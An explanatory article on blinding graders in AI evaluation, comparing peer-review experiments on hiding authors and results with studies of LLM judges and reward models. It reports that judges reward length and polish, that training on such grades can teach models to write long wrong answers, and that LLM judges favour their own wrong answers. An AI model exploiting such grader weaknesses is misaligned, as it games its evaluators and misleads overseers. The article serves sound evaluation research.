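# Hiding content from graders to judge form alone in AI assessment

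## What does it mean to blind a grader, and what are form and content?

Blinding a grader means hiding information from them so that it cannot affect the grade. Many scientific journals hide authors' names from reviewers for this reason, and researchers who evaluate artificial intelligence have borrowed the practice, usually by hiding which AI system wrote an answer. A more radical kind of blinding hides what the answer claims, so the grader judges only how the answer makes its case.

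People do some of this grading. On Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models. The site reveals the names after the vote, and only votes cast before then count towards its rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Other AI models do much of the rest. An LLM judge is a large language model that a researcher prompts to score an answer or pick the better of two. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) attributes the popularity of LLM judges to their flexibility and how closely they match human preferences.

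A reward model does a similar job, but developers train it specifically to score answers, typically by fitting it to choices people have already made. Arena trained one on millions of votes and, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026), began ranking models with it in July 2026. Arena reports that its text reward model predicts visitors' preferences 8–10% more accurately than LLM judges such as GPT-5. A model trained to imitate votes will presumably also favor whatever swayed the voters, including polish.

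Developers use grades to train systems as well as to rank them. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), an LLM judge compared each answer with a known correct one, and the model in training earned a reward of 1 if the judge called its answer correct and 0 otherwise. The paper cautions that a weaker judge may accept very long wrong answers. Training would then teach the model to write long answers, whether or not they are correct.

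### Form and content

Form is an answer's wording, layout, tone and order, and the visible structure of its argument. Content is what the answer claims, including its conclusion and the facts behind it. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) write content and form as a pair (S, T), where S is substance and T is presentation. The notation works for any answer, but they study research ideas, so their S includes the research problem and the proposed mechanism, and their T includes wordiness, narrative structure and confidence.

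A reply to a question about cooking at altitude might be: "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, because the air pressure there is lower." A writer can change the form and keep the content: "Great question! Air pressure is lower on a mountain. So water boils at a LOWER temperature there!" The tone and order have changed, but the claim and the reason are the same. A writer can also change the content and keep the form by replacing one word: "Water boils at a higher temperature on a mountain, because the air pressure there is lower." This sentence is false, but it has the same length, tone and layout as the original, and "because" still joins a claim to a reason.

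The example also shows that form and content can be hard to separate. Anyone can see that the false sentence offers a reason, but judging whether the reason supports the claim requires knowing some physics, so that judgment belongs to content. Confidence is also hard to classify. Ji and colleagues count it as presentation, but a writer who replaces "may" with "will" has arguably changed the claim as well as the tone.

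A grade of content alone must stay the same when only T changes, so the calm and the excited answers about boiling water should get equal marks. A grade of form alone must respond to changes in T but stay the same when only S changes, so the true and the false sentence should get equal marks.

Much of the evidence on judging form without content comes from work with the opposite aim, because any experiment that varies form or content while holding the other fixed shows something about what graders respond to. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) tested whether untidy writing explains why LLM judges misgrade students' mathematics, and found that tidying it did little to correct the grades. The study took 72 solutions on which a judge's grade had been off by two points or more, rewrote each in a standard format with its logic intact, and ran the judge again. The grade was still off by at least two points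 in 88.9% of cases, and exact matches rose only from 0% to 2.8%. Even that small gain might be partly luck, since the sample consisted entirely of failures and a few grades could have improved on a second attempt anyway.

LLM judges may be better at grading form than substance. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked AI-written papers for a Polish legal qualifying exam, with the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis in its prompt. Its scores for style and language were broadly similar to those of the human examining committee. Its scores for substance were far higher than the committee's, particularly for the use of legal provisions and the flow of logic, where the committee had found many weak points. This is only modest encouragement for form-only grading, because GPT-4o could see the content while it scored the style, and we can't tell whether its judgment of one affected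 its judgment of the other. "Flow of logic" could also count as either form or content.

### What graders can do without

Source blinding, which means hiding who or what wrote an answer, is common. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, asked 149 physicians to compare pairs of answers from four AI systems, with the vendors' names hidden and both answers in an identical layout. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) hid more from its graders, who saw transcripts under random codes, without formatting markers or information about length. They did not know the study's hypothesis or that the transcripts came in matched pairs.

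Blinding can fail through leakage, where the hidden information still affects the grade through clues in the text or the grader's own beliefs. Feng and colleagues suspected that citations would reveal the vendors, because AI systems differ in what they cite and how, so they based their main analysis on physicians who saw answers without citations. Arena's visitors sometimes ask a model its name before they vote. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a filter that removes such conversations, which account for less than 4% of votes.

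Even when source blinding works, it leaves form in full view. In the physicians' comparisons, every system came out ahead on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two. Longer answers may of course contain more that is correct, so this is not proof of bias. (OpenEvidence, the company behind one of the four systems, ran the survey, although the researchers who analysed it were independent of the company.)

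A grader can also judge an answer without seeing its conclusion. Journals that practise results-blind review ask reviewers to assess a study's question and methods before they see its findings. For an AI answer, this would mean showing the grader the reasoning but not the final line.

Withholding the reference answer, the model solution a grader would normally check against, has a large effect on judgments of correctness. Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement between LLM judges and human experts with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa was 0.69 with an expert-written reference, 0.46 with none, and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. Hiding the reference is therefore a mistake when grading correctness, but it helps when grading form, because seeing the reference lets correctness influence the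 grade.

Evaluators can even hide the question from a grader. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed the problem statement and found that reward models' scores hardly changed. The scores changed considerably when they altered numbers in the solution or disrupted the flow of its reasoning. Some reward models may already be grading something close to form without anyone intending it. The match with form is imperfect, because changing a number alters the solution's content as well as the consistency between its steps.

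A study can also hide each grader's scores from the others, so that one person's opinion does not influence the rest. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of errors in AI answers, could not see each other's judgments.

The most drastic option is to hide the meaning of the words by masking, which means altering or removing part of a text so that the grader cannot see it. If invented words replace the real ones, the sentence about water might become "Florn grets at a lower dask on a tull, because the pim vorn there is lower." A reader can still see a claim followed by a reason, but cannot tell that the topic is water or whether "lower" should be "higher".

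The meaning of "double-blind" varies with the setting. In peer review, it means that author and reviewer are anonymous to each other (Largent and Snodgrass, 2016, *Blind Peer Review by Academic Journals*). In *Plausibility as Failure*, the evaluators did not know which model they were scoring, and the analysts knew neither the models nor the evaluators. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a secure computing arrangement in which a model's owner cannot see the test questions and the tester cannot see the model's internal parameters. This arrangement protects trade secrets and keeps test questions out of training data, but it does not hide any part of an answer from a grader.

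### Removing, instructing, correcting

The methods in the previous section all remove information before the grader sees the answer. Two other methods have the same goal but require fewer resources.

One approach is to leave the information in place and tell the grader to ignore it. *ConsistRM* (2026), which trains reward models that write out an analysis before they choose, uses a prompt that includes the line "The length of the responses should not sway your evaluation" and an instruction to disregard the order of the two answers. For form-only grading, the grader would be told to disregard whether the answer is true. Instructions are easy to add, but they work only if the grader can comply, and Ji and colleagues found that asking LLM judges to consider the influence of style did not, on average, make them less sensitive to it.

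The other is to let the grader see everything and correct the scores afterwards. In 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, did this for Arena's rankings. Arena rates models with the Bradley–Terry method, which infers each model's strength from the pattern of wins and losses. Li and colleagues added terms for style:

P(left answer wins) = σ(β_left − β_right + γ·z)

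Here β is a model's strength, z lists the style differences between the two answers, and γ holds the weight voters gave each difference. The function σ turns any number into a probability. Fitting β and γ to the votes gives the model's strength, β, with the effect of the measured elements of style removed.

The style features were length and the number of headers, bold passages and lists. Li and colleagues divided each difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 500 gives about 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives about 0.33. Length mattered most. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) later extended the method to tone. In May 2026 Arena used the same method to offset two other advantages, one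 for the answer on the left and one for models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that correction is limited because the votes are observational data and length may go together with real quality, as when a model explains its reasoning step by step. A regression cannot fully separate a preference for long answers from a preference for good answers that happen to be long. Form-only grading would face the same problem in reverse. If well-organised answers are also more often correct, subtracting the effect of correctness may remove part of the effect of form as well. The method also needs many votes and a list of features that someone has thought to measure, so it is of little help to someone grading a single answer.

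Removing the content doesn't depend on the grader's ability to ignore it or on the analyst's list. In principle, this makes removal the most secure of these approaches, provided that the remaining text doesn't reveal what was removed and is still intact enough to judge.

### The case for a form-only score

Scoring an answer without regard to its truth is more attractive when nobody can readily establish the truth. Krumdick and colleagues found that LLM judges without a reference answer agreed closely with experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves. On harder questions, a judge's verdict that an answer is correct is much less reliable. The judge may still be able to tell whether the answer gives a reason for each step and states its assumptions where a specialist could find them. Such an answer can be wrong, but it should be easier to check, which matters to an overseer with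 limited expert time.

Ordinary preference votes don't provide this information, because they mix form and content in unknown proportions. Arena extracted more than two million claims from AI answers and had search agents estimate whether each was true. The models that visitors preferred were only slightly more factual than the others. In response, Arena left style in the votes, arguing that good communication deserves credit, and measured factual accuracy separately. Someone who wants to know whether reasoning is orderly has a similar reason to measure that separately.

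Another reason to hide content is that a grader who already believes a conclusion may overrate the argument for it. A developer who trains a model on such grades will teach it to tell graders what they already think. A grader who never learns the conclusion cannot make this mistake. Peer reviewers have the same failing. Largent and Snodgrass's list of biases that affect journals includes "confirmatory bias", the tendency to accept results that fit established theories and discredit those that do not. They doubt that blinding could address every bias on their list, and hiding an author's name does not restrain a reviewer who dislikes the findings.

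## What has peer review learned from hiding authors and results?

In peer review, hiding authors is more common than hiding results and has been tested in large experiments. Hiding results is the closer precedent for form-only grading because it hides part of the content.

### Hiding the author

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) measured how much an author's fame affects peer review. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university, had written a finance paper together. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some saw only Inoua's and some saw no name. The team kept the paper off the internet so reviewers could not look up who had written it.

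Sixty-five percent of the reviewers who saw Inoua's name recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 23% of those who saw Smith's. All of these reviewers had accepted an invitation that named no author, so the name could not have affected who agreed to take part.

The name also changed reviewers' answers to narrower questions to which it was irrelevant. Those who saw Smith's name rated the manuscript higher on both content (how well the data supported the conclusions) and form (how well the manuscript was organised).

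The experiment used a single paper and an extreme contrast in fame, so the effect is probably smaller for ordinary submissions. HealthDay's *Reviewers More Likely to Accept Single-Blind Manuscripts* describes a trial that found the same pattern. In it, 119 reviewers read a fabricated orthopaedics paper that contained five subtle errors and was supposedly by two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Of the reviewers who saw the names, 87% recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who did not. *Prestige over merit* (2025) investigates whether LLM reviewers also favour prestigious authors.

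Some reviewers might defend this behaviour because a Nobel laureate presumably writes better papers than most people, so the name could be useful evidence. In *No Peeking*, Ballantyne and Celniker (2024) imagine a reviewer who knows that 95% of an author's past papers were good, and whose own judgment is less reliable than that. This reviewer would do better to trust the name. But Ballantyne and Celniker argue that real reviewers cannot tell when a track record is that dependable, because an author's published work leaves out the failures and standards may slip after a promotion.

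*Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that bears on this argument, using 530 real submissions to an academic conference. According to INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025), more than 100 reviewers took part, half of whom saw the authors' names, and every submission received at least three reviews with names shown and three with names hidden. If names carried useful information, the reviewers who saw them should have predicted better, but both sets of scores predicted eventual publication about equally well. Neither predicted the quality of the accepted talks.

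Hiding names had mixed effects on fairness. Reviewers who saw names favoured senior coauthors, and they rated submissions with Asian first authors lower than those with White first authors. Hiding the names reduced both tendencies. However, male first authors scored slightly higher than female ones in both conditions, and the gap was somewhat larger when names were hidden. In an earlier draft, Pleskac and colleagues suggested that blinding may also stop reviewers from considering that an author belongs to an under-represented group.

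Hiding names also leaves differences in the writing visible. *Is Blinded Review Enough?* reports a gender gap in the scores of research proposals even though reviewers did not know who wrote them. Men and women differed in how often they used broad and narrow words, which seemed to explain much of the gap. The wording that earned higher scores did not predict more innovative work afterwards.

Disagreement among reviewers was the largest effect in the conference experiment. Only 40% of the top submissions under one system were also top submissions under the other. Pleskac suggested that conferences might as well use a lottery to choose among the best. Hiding the author also doesn't make reviewers better at finding weaknesses. In one trial that Largent and Snodgrass discuss, researchers introduced eight weaknesses into a medical paper, and reviewers who did not know who wrote it found no more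 of them than reviewers who did.

### How often reviewers guess the author

Blinding may also fail because reviewers work out who the author is. In the studies that Largent and Snodgrass collected, blinding succeeded between 53% and 79% of the time.

Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, asked reviewers at three computer science conferences to name an author if they thought they could. Between 74% and 90% of reviews contained no correct guess. When reviewers did guess, they were right 72–85% of the time. Those who considered themselves experts on the topic guessed more often than others, but not significantly more accurately than reviewers who were merely knowledgeable. (The researchers had run the review process at these conferences and favoured blinding.)

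At one of the conferences, the most common clue was the paper's topic. Reviewers mentioned it more than twice as often as obvious slips, such as a reference to the authors' own earlier work. An editor can delete these slips but can't remove the topic, because reviewers need it to judge the paper.

At another of the conferences, the acceptance rate was 7% for papers whose authors nobody tried to guess, 22% for papers with at least one correct guess, and 25% for papers with only wrong guesses. Papers with only wrong guesses were accepted at least as often as those with a correct one, so knowing the real author cannot explain the higher rates. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that reviewers tend to connect work they already admire with well-known researchers.

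Language models make it easier to guess a paper's author. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave a model a paper's title and abstract and asked it to pick the author from five researchers in the same field. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, was right 42% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Twenty graduate researchers were right only 11% of the time, but they made just 100 guesses in total and oddly scored below chance, so their result may understate what a well-informed reviewer could do. The model was tested on far more papers, and newer models would presumably do better.

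The model had only a few sentences of prose and no citations. Gloire and Mitra attribute its success to the characteristic ways researchers choose and frame their problems. If they are right, the content itself helps to identify the author, so no editor can completely hide who wrote a paper while showing what it says.

### Hiding the result

In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) tested whether reviewers judge a method by its result. He sent a short paper to 75 reviewers from a journal that championed behaviourist psychology. The paper described an invented study on the controversial question of whether rewarding children for an activity reduces their interest in it once the rewards stop. Behaviourists generally denied that it did. Every copy had the same introduction and methods section.

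One group of reviewers saw a graph that supported the behaviourist view. Another saw the same graph with two labels swapped, so it supported the opposite view. Mahoney showed a third group no results and told them that this part was still in preparation. The other two groups saw ambiguous results, with a discussion that interpreted them in favour of the behaviourist view for one group and against it for the other.

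Sixty-seven reviewers replied. The table gives their average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6, and the share who noticed a mistake in the methods section.

| What the reviewers saw | Rating of the method | Recommendation to publish | Noticed the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results supporting their view | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Results opposing their view | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| No results | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |
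| Ambiguous results, favourable discussion | 2.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Ambiguous results, unfavourable discussion | 2.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

Reviewers who read an unwelcome result thought less of the method that had produced it. They were also much more likely to notice that the paper described dividing eight children into groups of three, a mistake Mahoney had made by accident. Apparently reviewers read more critically when they disliked the result.

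The groups were small, with around 13 reviewers each. The difference in method ratings between the supporting and opposing versions was statistically significant, but the variation across all five groups was not. Reviewers also hardly agreed about the method. Their agreement was 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, although they had expected about 0.69.

A larger trial by Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues (2010) confirmed the pattern. They fabricated two versions of a medical trial report, one with a positive finding and one that found no difference, and planted errors in both. Each reviewer saw one version. There were 210 reviewers from two orthopaedics journals, according to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary from EASE, an association of science editors. Of those who read the positive version, 97.3% recommended publication, compared with 80.0% of those who read the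 other. Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* reports that reviewers found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the no-difference version, and that they scored the methods section higher in the positive version (8.24 compared with 7.53).

The methods scores are the clearest evidence here that content biases judgments of method. Reviewers might have recommended the positive version more often for a good reason, such as thinking its finding more useful to doctors. The number of errors they found depends partly on how hard they looked, so it reflects effort as well as judgment. The methods score avoids both problems because reviewers were rating a single section that was identical, word for word, in both versions. The difference in scores must have come from something outside that section. A surprising result can be a legitimate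 reason to doubt a method, but a trial that finds no difference is hardly surprising.

The gap of 0.71 points is modest. Mahoney found a wider gap on a shorter scale, perhaps because his reviewers had a personal stake in the theory or because there were so few of them.

### Attempts at a cure

Journals can keep a study's results from influencing how reviewers judge its methods by withholding the results at first. Ballantyne and Celniker point out that what a reviewer should not see depends on the task. The results are irrelevant to whether a method was suitable, but reviewers need them to judge whether the data support the conclusions. In what Ballantyne and Celniker call tiered review, reviewers see the results only after they have assessed the methods.

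Registered reports, which the journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013, apply the same idea before the study takes place. Authors submit their research question, theory and methods, and the journal decides whether to accept the paper in principle. Reviewers cannot learn the result from the text at this stage because the authors have not yet collected the data. Once the study is done, reviewers check that the authors kept to the plan and that the data justify the conclusions.

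In 2016 *Comparative Political Studies* tried results-free review in a special issue. Some authors submitted plans for future research, and others submitted finished papers with the results removed. The journal sent ten manuscripts to reviewers and accepted three, according to guest editor Mike Findley in Retraction Watch's *We’re blinded by positive results. So what if we removed them?*. The results of one study did not support its hypothesis, and those of another supported it only in part. Findley thought this suggested that results-free review would lead to more such findings being published, although three papers are very little evidence.

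Reviewers still wanted significant results when the results were hidden. "Reviewers and editors want results," the guest editors wrote on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, adding that they judge unpublished research with results in mind. To endorse a study, reviewers had to believe it would be interesting even if it found nothing, and many struggled to see the value of a null finding. Some did not believe that the authors had no results yet. The reviewers' own expectations about results still influenced their judgments, and editors can't remove those expectations by editing a manuscript.

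One reviewer, Matt Winters, found papers more enjoyable to read when the authors had findings to announce, and wondered how far persuasive prose had influenced earlier reviews. This suggests that removing the results from a finished paper may not fully hide them. The authors wrote the rest knowing how the study had turned out, and their confidence may show in the introduction.

The journal's permanent editors, Ben Ansell and David Samuels, said they were unlikely to repeat the exercise. They objected that reviewers without data cannot question the analysis, and that dishonest authors could write a "plan" after seeing their results. Nearly all the submissions were experiments or something similar. Ansell and Samuels thought the format unworkable for many other kinds of research, and the guest editors agreed that it suited descriptive and exploratory work poorly.

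In *Conclusion-Blind Review*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes that authors write at least two versions of a paper, with opposite conclusions, and reveal which is real only after the journal has accepted the paper. Reviewers would have a complete paper to read, and authors could post all the versions online without spoiling the blinding.

Hanson got the idea from the physicist Riley Newman. As a student, Hanson had helped Newman measure the strength of gravity at short distances. Researchers doing such work can be tempted to keep correcting "mistakes" until they get the number they expect. So Newman gave a colleague the exact value of one key quantity and used an altered value himself. He asked for the true value only after he had done all he could to reduce errors, and then published whatever result it gave.

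Hanson's scheme would turn Mahoney's experiment into a routine procedure, but it works only if both versions are equally believable. Authors would have to invent the findings of the false version, and they might argue for the real one with more conviction. A reviewer who knows the field might also guess which result is more likely. One reader of Hanson's post worried that reviewers without a conclusion to judge might judge the topic instead.

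Journalists face a similar choice when they decide which studies to report. In *Can Results-Blind Selection Improve Science Communication?*, Tullett, Lewis and colleagues (2026) asked 413 journalists, editors, journalism teachers and graduate students to rate their interest in real psychology studies. Half read summaries with the results, and half read summaries without them. Some of the studies had replicated (other researchers had repeated them and found the same thing), but the participants did not know which.

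The team expected that surprising results would draw journalists towards the less reliable studies. In fact participants preferred the studies that had replicated, by 4.39 to 3.77 on a seven-point scale, and the size of this preference did not depend on whether they saw the results. Hiding the results therefore did not improve their choices, but it did not make them worse. The question and the method seem to have been enough to go on. (Participants may partly have been judging whether the idea was plausible, which they could do without seeing any results.)

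Hiding results showed some promise against confirmation bias. Participants gave their opinions on three disputed topics, such as whether stereotypes harm girls' performance in mathematics, and then rated studies on both sides. Participants who saw the results rated studies that agreed with them 0.18 points higher than studies that disagreed, while those who did not see the results rated them 0.11 points lower. The difference between the groups was small but statistically significant. Neither preference was significant by itself, so there may have been little bias to remove.

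### From papers to chatbot answers

The peer-review experiments support the main worry behind form-only grading, that content affects how graders judge form. Mahoney's and Emerson's reviewers were specialists answering a specific question about a paper's method, and the paper's result still affected their answers. People who grade AI output are probably affected too. Tiered review suggests a practical remedy, which is for graders to record a score for the reasoning before they see the conclusion.

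However, results-blind review differs from form-only grading because reviewers still judge content when they decide whether the sample is large enough and the comparison is fair. Since the journals hid only the conclusion, their experience is direct evidence about hiding conclusions, but just a rough guide to what would happen if graders had to ignore truth altogether.

Even conclusion blinding is harder with a chatbot's output than with a scientific paper. Scientists normally choose their method before they know the results and describe it in a separate section, so an editor can remove the results and leave a text that still makes sense. Some AI output can be divided in a similar way. If an AI system writes a plan for an experiment before running it, a grader can assess the plan much as a journal assesses a registered report.

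In most answers, the conclusion is hard to hide without also hiding the reasoning. An algebra solution may put the final answer on its own line, but deleting "x = 4" hides very little if the line above is "3x = 12". Ordinary advice is harder still. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether they must pay to repair a broken boiler, and it answers "No" and explains that the landlord is responsible. The explanation makes the conclusion obvious even if the "No" is deleted, and deleting the explanation too would leave no reasoning to grade.

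## Does hiding who wrote an answer make the grading fair?

Hiding who wrote an AI answer may only require deleting a name, whereas hiding its conclusion is difficult. Removing the name is worthwhile because labels change the grades that people and LLM judges give, but it does not guarantee a fair grade. An LLM judge may still recognise its own style, and it may favour a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake.

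### What a label does to a grade

*Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether authorship labels change how far people trust answers to health questions. Health professionals wrote some of the answers and GPT-4o wrote the rest. The researchers labelled answers "Human Authored" or "AI-Generated" regardless of who wrote them, so they could compare ratings of the same text under both labels. Forty people without medical training each read 12 answers and rated their trust in them from 1 to 5.

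Trust averaged 3.80 under the human label and 3.67 under the AI label. The real author made a bigger difference, with GPT-4o's answers averaging 3.85 and the professionals' 3.62. Participants preferred the AI's answers but rated them lower when they were labeled as AI-written. The highest ratings (3.92) went to GPT-4o's answers under a human label, and the lowest (3.56) went to the professionals' answers under an AI label.

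Eye tracking showed that participants looked more at the label when it was "human" and more at the answer when the label was "AI". Similarly, Mahoney's peer reviewers noticed more mistakes in a paper when they disliked its result. A label can therefore affect how carefully someone reads, as well as the grade they give.

Eight LLM judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did the same task. All of them gave higher trust scores to answers with the human label, and most of the differences were statistically significant. Sun and colleagues also measured how much weight six models' internal calculations gave to each part of the text. The label received more weight per word than the answer, but a meaningless placeholder in the same position received the most, which weakens this evidence.

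A reader might reasonably consider who wrote medical advice when deciding whether to trust it, but the author should matter less to whether an argument is logical. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to judge the logic of arguments. Each participant read 32 comments on news stories, and half of the comments contained a fallacy such as a hasty generalisation or a false dilemma. Some participants were told that a human had written the comments, some that an AI had, and some that the two had worked together. A control group saw no label. People had in fact written all the comments with AI assistance.

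Fallacious comments scored about 3.4 out of 5 for logic when a human was labeled as the main author, and between 2.4 and 2.6 when an AI was labeled as the main author or there was no label. Sound comments received similar scores in every group. Participants who saw the human label finished about three minutes sooner. Spotting these fallacies requires little outside knowledge, so the task is close to a judgment of form, yet the human label raised the fallacious comments' scores by almost a full point.

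The LLM judges did much better here. Nahar and colleagues gave the comments to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found no significant difference between any two labels. The health study also used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the choice of models is unlikely to explain the different results. The question probably matters more. LLM judges may use a label when asked how trustworthy a text is, but largely ignore it when asked whether the text is logical. If so, labels affect form-only grading less than general grading, at least when LLMs do the grading.

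More specific labels can have much larger effects. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, such as healthcare systems and Taiwan's sovereignty. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each statement, from 0 to 100%. They rated each one once with no author named and nine more times with it attributed to different authors, including "a person", "a person from China" and each of the four models.

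When no author was named, average agreement was above 90%. Attributing the statements to an LLM changed it by less than one percentage point for every model. Attributing them to a person from China lowered Deepseek Reasoner's agreement by 6.2 points overall and by 24.4 points on international politics. Grok 2's agreement on international politics fell by 14.2 points.

The models' explanations suggest why. Deepseek Reasoner's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwanese independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a call for universal healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was described as "a person from the USA". Germani and Spitale think the models infer what the author ought to believe and judge the statement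 from that position. A judge that does this is grading how well the statement fits its author rather than whether it is right or well argued.

### Prestige and LLM reviewers

LLM reviewers also respond to an author's university, though the effect is small. *Prestige over merit* had GPT-4o-mini act as editor and reviewer for ten papers from the journal *PNAS*. The researchers attached 40 invented names to the papers, along with one of four real universities: Harvard, Stanford, and two much less prestigious public universities in the same states. They collected 402,500 responses.

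Listing a less prestigious university lowered the editor's quality scores by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. It also raised the reviewer's rate of recommending rejection from 6.7% to 7.2%. The average effects of gender and race were smaller, but the gap between women's and men's rejection rates was 1.6 percentage points less favourable to women at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford.

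These effects are far smaller than the 42-point gap in rejection rates between the Nobel laureate and the early-career researcher in Huber and colleagues' experiment with human reviewers. The comparison is rough, because an invented name at Harvard carries far less prestige than a real Nobel laureate's. The papers were also good enough for *PNAS*, so few were probably close to rejection. The researchers expect prestige to matter more for weaker papers.

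Part of the cause may be what the model learned in training. The researchers asked a related model, GPT-4.1-nano, to invent CVs for the same names and universities. It gave tenure (a permanent post) far more often to people at the prestigious universities, although tenure is actually more common at universities that do less research.

Showing any author made the reviewer more lenient. It recommended rejection 1.7 points less often when it saw a name and university than when it saw neither. An evaluator who hides who wrote some answers but not others could therefore introduce a new bias, even if none of the universities is prestigious.

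*Prestige over merit* recommends strict blinding. In principle this is easier with an LLM than with a human reviewer, because the model's only input is the text the software sends it.

### Recognising an author without a label

The researchers had to do more than delete the names. Before they disguised the papers, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six out of ten, even though it had no internet access and *PNAS* had published the papers after the model's training data ended. The titles and authors' names had apparently entered the training data earlier, through preprints and press coverage. The researchers changed the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify anyone.

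Style is a harder clue to remove because it runs through the whole text. It matters most when an LLM judges its own answers against a rival's, since the LLM may recognise and favour its own work (self-preference) even when nobody has told it who wrote the answers. Telling a model that it wrote something does not necessarily have this effect. In Germani and Spitale's experiment, three of the four models agreed less with statements when told they had written them than when they saw no author.

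Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to stop models from favouring their own answers by disguising the answers. They used multiple-choice questions about long passages, so they knew which answers were correct. Five models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to DeepSeek-V3, each chose an option and gave a short reason. Each model was then given the passage, the question and two unlabelled answers, and had to judge which answer was correct.

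Mahbub and Feng asked for each verdict on a pair of answers twice, swapping their order, and discarded the verdict if it changed. They kept only pairs with one right and one wrong answer to identify harmful self-preference, where a judge chooses its own wrong answer over a rival's right one. Stronger models were better judges overall, but their accuracy fell further when their own answer was the wrong one. DeepSeek-V3 beat its rivals 73% of the time by its own verdicts, but the true figure was 66%.

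The judges were then asked, in a separate prompt, which of the two answers they had written. In the harmful cases, judges were much more likely to choose a wrong answer if they identified it as their own (a correlation of 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect match).

If judges prefer their own answers because they recognise them, disguising those answers should reduce the preference. Mahbub and Feng used a model from outside the panel to replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Human raters compared 500 of the altered answers with the originals and found no difference in quality. After the changes, the judges recognised their own answers less often and chose the rival's correct answer more often. The same changes had much less effect when judges compared two other models' answers, which suggests that the synonyms worked mainly by hiding the author.

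The improvement was modest. Mahbub and Feng repeated the test on four more judges, whose accuracy in the harmful cases rose by three to seven percentage points. Mistral-Small gained the most, going from 27% to 34%, but it still chose its own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

The disguise also made some judges less accurate. A model is sometimes right to favour its own answer, and a disguise can weaken that preference too. Across all pairs, including those where the judge's own answer was correct, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

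Mahbub and Feng then tried a more thorough disguise. Each judge rewrote the rival's answer in its own words while keeping the meaning, so both answers had the judge's style. Self-preference increased, though they had expected it to fall further, and the judges became better at identifying their own answers.

Mahbub and Feng argue that judges can recognise an answer by its opinion as well as its style. Once two answers sound alike, the judge favours the one it agrees with. A model that chose option B when it answered the question will tend to choose option B again when it judges. They call this "shared belief". They conclude that no disguise can remove self-preference completely, because the judge would have to ignore what it believes is correct. Form-only grading requires the judge to do this, and it may fail even when explicitly instructed to.

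Shared belief may also explain some of the 0.63 correlation. A judge that is unsure which answer it wrote might pick the one it agrees with, then pick the same answer again when asked which is correct. The two responses would match even if recognition had no influence on the verdict. The synonym test is better evidence that style itself has an effect, because it changed two words without changing the opinion.

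Another test put style and belief in conflict by giving the judge its own wrong option defended in the rival's words, and the rival's correct option defended in the judge's words. The three larger models became more likely to choose the correct option, so familiar wording could outweigh their original choice. The two smaller models became less likely to choose it. Style and belief both affect the verdict, and which matters more seems to depend on the model.

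### How much of this is really self-preference?

Mahbub and Feng counted every vote for a judge's own wrong answer as harmful self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most such votes have little to do with authorship. If a model has answered a question wrongly, the question is probably hard for it, so it may also choose a wrong answer when judging, no matter who wrote that answer.

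To test this, they ran each comparison again with one change. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and kept the same correct rival. They could then calculate:

self-preference = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

Suppose a judge votes for its own wrong answers 40% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 35% of the time. The older method counts the full 40% as harmful self-preference. The new method counts only the five-percentage-point difference, because the judge would have made the other mistakes anyway.

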